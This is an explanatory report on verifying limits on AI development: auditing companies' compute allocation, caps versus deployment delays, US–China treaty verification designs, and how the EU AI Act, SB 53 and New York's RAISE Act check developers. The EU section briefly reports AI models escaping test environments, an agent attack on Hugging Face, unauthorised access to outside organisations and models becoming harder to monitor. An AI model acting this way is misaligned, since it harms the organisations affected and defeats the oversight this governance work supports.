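Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the result for an imaginary company before and after pacing:

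| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute for capabilities work falls by 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to serving customers and 14 to safeguards and other research. The company can therefore keep earning money from chips that it is no longer allowed to use for capabilities research.

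These are shares, so the amount of research also depends on the company's total compute. Once that total had grown to 3.3 times its original size, 20% of it would equal the original 66%. This would take about 13 months if compute tripled every year. The company would still do less research than it would have without the limit, but a regulator that wanted to hold research constant would have to keep lowering the percentage.

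Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would include the allocation, the method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would choose these projects at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If projects using 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category actually belonged in it, 30 draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but 97% over six. A reader would still have to recognise the misclassified project from its description.

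The reports could begin as part of the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible into documents where false statements carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that executives who faced this liability would check the figures carefully themselves.

In the final step, an auditor checks that the report is accurate and includes all of the company's compute. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee, but thought interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

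### Adding up unlike chips

A company may use several generations of Nvidia chips alongside Google's or Amazon's, so adding raw chip-hours would be misleading. The usual solution is to convert everything to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalent hours = chip-hours × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. If a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 TPUv7s for customers, research takes half the chip-hours but only about 30% of the total in H100-equivalents (100,000 ÷ 330,000). Swapping the two groups of chips would raise that share to 70%.

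The right ratio is debatable, because peak speed matters less for some work, such as generating answers, which is usually limited by memory speed. If another measure rated the TPUv7 at only 1.5 H100s, research on the H100s would account for 40% of the total instead of 30%, even though the chips were being used in the same way as before.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that readers can redo the calculation. A common set of ratios would be better if the figures had legal consequences. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) criticise a new California bill for letting each developer choose how to measure its operations. That choice would give developers with a wide mix of chips the most freedom to make their research share look small.

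### Where capabilities research ends

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and running AI systems that help with any of these. They acknowledge that the category has many borderline cases and no crisp definition, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it cannot add much to capabilities.

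That standard is sensible, but applying it requires the same judgement. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could both prevent accidents and improve the product. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, research on that method counts against the cap, which gives a company a reason to avoid some useful safety research. A looser rule would encourage the company to describe ordinary product research as safety work.

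The AI Futures Project's August proposal tried to avoid this judgement by requiring companies to publish the code and results of work they counted as safety research. A company that used this allowance for capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. The requirement would start at perhaps 5% of compute and rise to about 25% if the arrangement worked.

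The boundary between safety and capabilities research would matter even without a cap on capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take extra safety compute from customers or from capabilities research. In the main version, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered that probability by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how effectively compute improves safety, so they are not forecasts. A regulator who accepted the argument would set a minimum for safety research, and an auditor would still have to decide what counted toward it.

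### Customers' data and outside compute

Customer work can overlap with research, because a company can train its next model on customers' conversations or on data derived from them. The August proposal would have companies agree not to train on this data and not to buy AI-generated data from outside. VCAD allows such training but counts the compute under capabilities, which is why the illustration has a separate 2%. VCAD's approach is less disruptive, but the auditor has to trace data from the customer service into training.

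Some customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. The log would then contain only the account, the model and the number of tokens. An auditor could compare the volume with the customer's bills, which would support the claim that somebody bought the service. The auditor would learn little about whether the customer was doing AI research whose results might return to the company.

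Another company's compute is even harder to audit. A developer could keep perfect records of its own compute while another firm did research for it. Dean and Larsen propose that companies explicitly state that they are not using outside compute in this way. This would make a false statement easier to punish, but the auditor would still need evidence from contracts, payments, staff or the other firm. Chip registries and physical inspections can help find undeclared chips, but they don't help show who benefits from research on declared ones.

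### How large the error could be

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method could reliably verify a slowdown. A company that voluntarily publishes its allocation, with no limit to meet, has relatively little reason to misreport it, but under a cap it would benefit from every percentage point it could move out of the capabilities category.

They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under this pressure. The estimate comes from reasoning about how the measures would perform, not from a trial audit of a company. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

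Even if the estimate is right, its usefulness depends on the rule being checked. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, an auditor could easily confirm a cut from 66% to 20%. But a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap would allow. For a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 6% is about 100,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation. VCAD might therefore verify a broad shift of resources without ruling out a large secret training run.

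### Why slowing research matters

Lifland argues that a regulator should slow research as well as training runs. Researchers find better algorithms through many experiments, most of them much smaller than the final run. If a rule delays only the large runs, the improvements accumulate into what Lifland calls a "software overhang", and the next permitted run uses them all at once. Other countries could also steal the unused methods, or the methods could spread in other ways.

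Suppose research halves the compute needed for a given ability every three months. After a one-year delay, a training run of the same size would achieve what previously took 16 times as much compute. If the halving took a year, the run would achieve what previously took only twice as much. The argument is therefore strongest if AI speeds up AI research, which is also when advocates of pacing most want to slow development.

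A cap on research compute would help only if research needs the compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, finds evidence that it does. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below 50% after allowing for Anthropic's likely expansion of research compute alongside AI's help. One model that Tadepalli uses makes the speed of software progress proportional to

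labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, cutting compute from 66 units to 20 would reduce the speed to 58% of its former level if labour stayed the same. If AI agents did all the labour and their numbers fell in proportion to compute, the speed would drop to 30%. Automation could therefore make a compute cap more effective.

However, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation greatly. These estimates cover individual successful innovations, so they do not show how many failed experiments a company needs to run to find them. A cap on a company's total research compute would limit those experiments too.

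Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, would come a year later with a 15% cap from January 2027. They think a year would probably be too short to make the technology safe, and want governments to use that time to arrange a longer slowdown.

### Capability triggers and delayed use

Lifland claims that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs VCAD. A company could break any such rule by using compute that nobody is watching. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs some assurance that they apply everywhere.

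IFP proposes a conditional alternative in which officials would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. The government would wait until a company crossed a threshold before encouraging it to move resources towards customers, new applications or safety research. IFP warns against slowing AI lightly, because AI could bring benefits, and says that even slowed progress might still be much faster than today's.

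This arrangement could begin with capability tests and information about how far AI has automated research. But after a trigger, officials would need to know whether the company had moved its resources, which VCAD is meant to check. IFP's plan therefore supports a weaker version of Lifland's claim, that governments should have the audit ready but need not impose a cap from the start.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this worthwhile but weaker than other forms of pacing. Developers can game the measure, and it misses improvements made after pre-training. The limit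 also covers only models that an auditor knows about.

Another approach is to delay the use of new models in AI research, for example by requiring a company to use models that are at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider compute caps about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap takes effect immediately, while a delay does more once AI can carry out most of the research. They note that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers restrictions on internal use to moving compute.

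Enforcing a delay would require records of which model each job used, a way to recognise AI research, and confidence that no chips were missing, but nobody would need to calculate what percentage of compute went to capabilities. So Lifland's case is convincing for the logs and the chip inventory but weaker for the full breakdown of compute. Lifland accepts that the breakdown need not be public for most of these purposes.

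In August, the AI Futures Project itself identified another weakness of caps. A cap set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. Rules based on a company's current risk could target the dangerous period better, but they require much more subjective judgements. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure, but that they also look fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them with safety requirements and limits on the speed of progress.

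### No company has adopted it yet

No leading AI company had publicly adopted VCAD by early December 2026. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move some compute from research to inference, but this does not commit Meta to letting anyone audit the split. Anthropic has chosen a delay instead. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders would need job-level records to confirm that Anthropic was observing the 14-day wait.

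The California bill, SB 27, would make part of the idea compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it on 8 December, and it is not yet law. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research from April 2027 and require them to publish their allocations. Independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, support it but call the verification too weak and too slow.

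## Combining the methods to check an international agreement

A court can hold a company accountable for lying to an auditor, but no court has that power over the United States and China. Each country would have to judge the other's compliance from evidence it had reason to trust. Because each would also assume that the other might have found a way around any single check, designers of agreements combine checks that fail for different reasons.

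### Why two checks can be no better than one

Suppose that each of two checks misses 20% of violations. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of violations. If the checks are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if both start from the same chip registry, and every violation they miss involves chips absent from it, then anything that gets past the first check also gets past the second, and the pair still misses 20%.

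Adding more checks doesn't solve this problem. Six independent checks of this quality would miss only about one violation in 16,000, but if a single weakness hid 5% of violations from all six, they would miss at least one in 20.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. Suppose two independent checks each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of compliant sites. About 2% of compliant sites will then trigger at least one alarm. Waiting for both alarms before acting would cut false accusations to 0.01% of compliant sites, but the verifier would miss 36% of violations instead of 4%. It makes more sense to ask questions after one alarm and reserve stronger measures for cases where independent checks agree.

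### Four designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and call the layers largely independent. But some share weaknesses. Taps and sensors would both probably send their data to small computing clusters that the two sides trust, so a compromised cluster could defeat both. Whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation. A power sensor and a foreign intelligence agency make a better pair because they share far fewer weaknesses.

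Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, look for methods that would work even in difficult conditions. They make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve.
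- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

The report has three main findings. States could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and with serious effort could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Detailed rules for mobile AI devices, especially weapons, would remain very hard to verify for technical and political reasons. Research and policy changes now would reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

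Harack and colleagues propose that hardware at each data centre produce cryptographic commitments to the code, weights and data in use. The country being checked would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, run the other side's secret tests and release only the results. The commitments could come from confidential computing or from new network devices. Using both would give the verifier two sources of evidence, but both would depend on the neutral data centre.

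The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. It limits new training runs and bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. Within 120 days, each country must place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. It must update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A training run above 10²² FLOP may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing.

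The limit on cluster size is meant to make secret training impractically slow. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit for a new model. But Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites only down to about 10,000 H100s, and a site of that size could perform that many operations in three days. To find smaller sites, the treaty relies mostly on each country's own authorities, working with international inspectors, which is a serious weakness if the government itself is cheating.

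The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which relies on keeping nearly all AI chips in audited data centres, would slow AI development without stopping it immediately. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, companies could keep developing AI up to a capability ceiling that the United States and China would raise together. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of top human experts.

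| Design | What it restricts | Main evidence | Access needed | When it could work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Whatever the parties agree for work using thousands of chips for months | Chips, taps, sensors, staff and intelligence | Devices beside the chips; contact with staff | Staff-based checks soon; the rest after much more research |
| Oxford Martin report (Harack and colleagues) | Mainly computing in data centres | Commitments tested in a neutral data centre | Inspection and constant monitoring of the hardware | Within a few years |
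| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews and intelligence | Continuous physical access to all but the smallest clusters | Chips in declared sites within 120 days |
| Plan A | The pace at which AI becomes more capable | Chip tracing, audited data centres and public research | Rival auditors on site; disclosure of research methods | One to two years for the technology |

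### The quickest checks are the most intrusive

International inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. These checks need no new technology, but they require a country to let foreign officials into its most valuable computing sites.

Inspectors would also learn little about what the chips were doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The draft treaty therefore has a fallback, which *How to Catch a GPU* describes. Owners switch off any hardware whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. This gives very strong evidence, because a chip without power cannot train anything, but it also stops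 the chip from serving customers.

Finer methods would let data centres keep running while revealing less to inspectors. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, far sooner than new features inside the chips could become widespread. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the initial cost of Plan A's verification hardware at less than $10 billion. The hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

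These estimates are for equipment that no determined state has yet tried to defeat. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. If an agreement required sites to stay idle at first, the country with more chips would lose more while it waited for reliable tools, so it has a particular reason to pay for the research before signing.

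### What nuclear inspection can teach

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines three kinds of evidence: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information, including news and tips from other states. The agency compares the three for each country about once a year, and Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work.

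Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and discusses three in detail. A public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments would be the easiest to create because it would not need anyone's permission. Fuller voluntary reporting would depend on companies' goodwill. An itemised inventory of data-centre hardware would be closest to nuclear accounting, but Krawec rates it the least feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

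Past treaties also offer more specific models. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty. From the Chemical Weapons Convention, they borrow "challenge inspections", which a country can request at a suspicious site. Taiwan could be an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would probably object to its joining as a state. However, Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

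The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No equivalent test reveals a harmful outcome from AI in advance.

The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb also changes little, while better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given AI ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this compute falls threefold each year. At that rate, their treaty's fixed limits would, after a little over four years, allow a model as capable as one they originally banned to be trained without any monitoring.

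Kokotajlo points to a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that could make agreement on AI easier. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm the country itself, but a country might lose control of its own AI, or a leader might use AI to seize power at home. Governments that believed this would have a reason to accept limits even if they expected to win the race.

Nuclear non-proliferation has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they could not accept similar failures for AI.

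### A joint US–Chinese paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) sets out three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and audits would fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and chip registries and network taps under infrastructure. Because the approaches are complementary, the United States and China could begin with whichever was ready and add others later.

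The paper, which does not commit either government to anything, examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check. It also discusses how to develop verification tools that both countries trust. Developing them jointly matters because each country would otherwise have reason to suspect hidden flaws in the other's equipment. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements would need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

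### Objection: progress will continue outside the monitored sites

A treaty that relies on monitoring large data centres may fail if researchers find ways to train dangerous models with far fewer chips. This could happen abruptly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

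*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposed agreements and finds that they pay more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding hidden ones. Seven use on-site inspectors, for example, but only five protect whistleblowers. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden sites fails first, because smaller secret sites are harder to distinguish from other buildings. Inspectors can still monitor declared chips however little compute a violation takes.

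Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in permitted training runs, since these would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores ways to check compliance with such rules, warns that its findings could help people evade them. The restrictions could probably stop large teams that need many chips for experiments, but they would be much less reliable against a few people working on theory.

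A related problem is that growth in compute shortens the time available to catch cheating, even if algorithms don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in development by a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower secretly resumes development, and the leader must discover this and respond before the follower catches up. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up. In the model, installed compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.7 months.

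Less time to respond means that the leader needs closer and more expensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after 18.9 months:

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also commit to verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

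None of these comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A. The exact figures depend on assumed values, and Gan leaves out the security risk of letting rivals inspect a country's sites. But the example gives a good reason to make monitoring cheaper before an agreement begins and to limit compute growth during it.

Plan A lets compute grow. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) cites a critic, Tom Davidson, who compares the accumulating chips to "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch them to research if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo accepts that they might then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. To address this, the plan calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal began. Larsen suggests exploring a version that limits compute instead, which would be easier to enforce.

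### Objection: inspectors will learn too much

A state may fear that its rival will use inspections to steal model weights or identify military targets. The technical response described in Lawfare is to use the same kind of privacy-preserving computation that lets evaluators test hidden models. The neutral data centre in the Oxford Martin report is a version of this idea. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspections reveal less about it.

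These measures reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties must still trust the original declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and must believe that the other side will not use its access to spy. This is a fair criticism of calling Plan A "trustless", but a weaker argument against an agreement, because states have accepted inspections before without fully trusting one another.

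Citizens may also worry about their own governments. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's network taps could let officials read almost anything people send to an AI. Only a small amount of consumer computing, equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide, would come with a full guarantee that companies keep no record of conversations. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share had this guarantee. That would help, but a government could later withdraw the guarantee and leave the taps in place.

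### Objection: nobody has agreed what follows a violation

The same essay criticizes Plan A for having detailed methods for making computing visible but no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, US experts want to ban a Chinese company's new training method, while Chinese regulators consider it safe. The two presidents threaten each other and eventually agree to a ban. The countries' last resort is to destroy each other's computing power, and according to the essay, governments are unlikely to accept that risk without clear steps to take first.

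The Plan A author answered that open research and a credible threat would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better structure. Even if that is true, leaders would be taking a large risk on an unfinished agreement. In a discussion of the essay, its writer added that radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. That uncertainty makes a threat of destruction harder to use safely.

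The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the parties need not argue about motives. It also provides for a dispute process before countries take protective action. In an emergency, a technical body can tighten the limits for 30 days unless the United States or China vetoes the change.

A council of the two countries approves challenge inspections, and its decisions generally require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself unless the detailed inspection rules make an exception. Negotiators could close this loophole by giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot refuse.

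### Objection: leaders may ignore the evidence

Friedman argues that monitoring can help determine whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give that state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as warnings. Russia and the United States stopped fully observing New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The Iran deal lasted barely two years.

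Leaders can also remain in an agreement and explain away bad news. In some of Plan A's failure scenarios, the monitoring works but regulators approve systems whose risks they have underestimated. Publishing the evidence would make it harder to ignore, because scientists, opposition parties and other governments could judge it for themselves. But states will want to keep some evidence secret, particularly evidence from intelligence agencies, and publication does not force anyone to act.

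A credible threat to respond can deter a government that is weighing the consequences of cheating. In Gan's model, the other country resumes development if it discovers the cheating in time, because regaining its position is worth the extra risk. The threat is much less likely to deter a leader who believes that a secret project will succeed before anyone can respond.

Kokotajlo thinks an agreement would need constant contact between hundreds of officials in the two governments, more like the Allies' planning during the Second World War than a treaty that leaders sign and leave alone. Regular contact could help officials resolve an ambiguous alarm before it becomes a crisis. The agreement would still need leaders who want it to survive, and Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at only 5–20%.

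## What laws, companies and governments have put in place

Laws and declarations about AI contain many promises to disclose information but few ways of checking whether it is true. The table compares the main laws and declarations by what evidence they require, who checks it, and what can happen if the evidence is false or reveals a danger.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Evidence required | Who checks | Possible consequence |
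|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since 2 August | Technical documents, risk assessments, incident reports | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand access to a model | Fine of up to 3% of annual turnover; removal from the market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of meeting the Act | Safety framework and a report on each model | AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators | As under the Act |
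| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Companies' safety policies | Twelve published by December 2025 | Mostly the company's own tests | The company and anyone it invites | Bad publicity, unless a law makes the policy binding |
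| UK and US government testing | Under way; voluntary | Access to the model | Government testers | No penalty attached to the test |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating in Congress; Anthropic is revising it | Outside evaluations | Evaluators, who need no licence | A court could block a model |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Risk assessments and outside tests | Evaluators, including some inside laboratories | Government could block risky training |
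| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November | Outside tests "where appropriate"; incident alerts | Outside testers, where used | No common limit to enforce |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | Disclosure of risks and incidents | "Independent checks", still undefined | Undecided |
| US–China statements | Made in September and November | None published | Nobody named | None published |

### The EU AI Act

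The AI Act gives officials the strongest powers of any measure in the table. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents and test a model itself. A company can be fined for giving it incorrect or misleading information, even if its model is not dangerous. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

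The Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The code of practice gives developers a detailed way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must meet their obligations some other way. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and must normally arrange outside evaluations. They can skip the outside evaluations if they show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

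The code's rule on capability thresholds, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. But the company still chooses the levels and usually runs most of the tests, so the rule does not fix weak elicitation.

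Staffing limits how much of this the AI Office can check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received its first information requests. That leaves roughly one evaluator per company, whereas the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed three people on site for six days to examine one incident.

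An open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories include researchers, two members of the European Parliament and several civil-society groups, makes a similar criticism. According to the summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and the EU should develop the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Act already lets officials ask for much of the evidence this would need, but they lack the people and tools to check it at scale.

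### How the Commission has used its powers

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Companies whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on other developers' models. The two channels could produce evidence that does not come from the developer under investigation.

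The AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that one of the security questions was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. This question was relevant to two recent incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about these incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

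In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what each company had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of 6 December, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

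Companies have not filed every required report. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this case and the wider dispute about whether the Act applies to models still in testing.

The Commission says the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main pre-training run. But the Act exempts research, and the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori points out that it is product legislation, written around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Commission's position is strongest for a model the developer later sells in Europe, because the developer should have assessed its risks during training. It is weaker for a research prototype the developer never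 means to sell, like the one mainly behind the Hugging Face attack. Unless the Commission or a court settles this, the EU's strongest powers may not cover some of the most dangerous systems.

Under draft EU rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This could give the EU time to build a case if a false statement came to light through a whistleblower or an old log long after the company made it.

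### California and New York

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first US law to regulate the developers of frontier models. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes previously voluntary promises legally binding.

The strength of those duties depends heavily on what the company promised. By May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, but only twelve had done so by December 2025. METR compared the twelve and found the following commitments:

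| Commitment | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 of 12 |

SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they set thresholds and use outside evaluators, but it does not set the thresholds itself or require outside audits. Developers can therefore keep a vague promise more easily than a precise one, and officials can more easily prove that a developer broke its framework than that the framework was too weak.

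The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers, and normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which would exclude most digital break-ins. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

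The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for the companies that face the law's heaviest duties. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005% of a year's sales.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. A dedicated office could develop the expertise to notice when a company's behaviour doesn't match its safety framework. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

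### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit is the largest enforcement action so far, and it relies mainly on much older kinds of law. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI.

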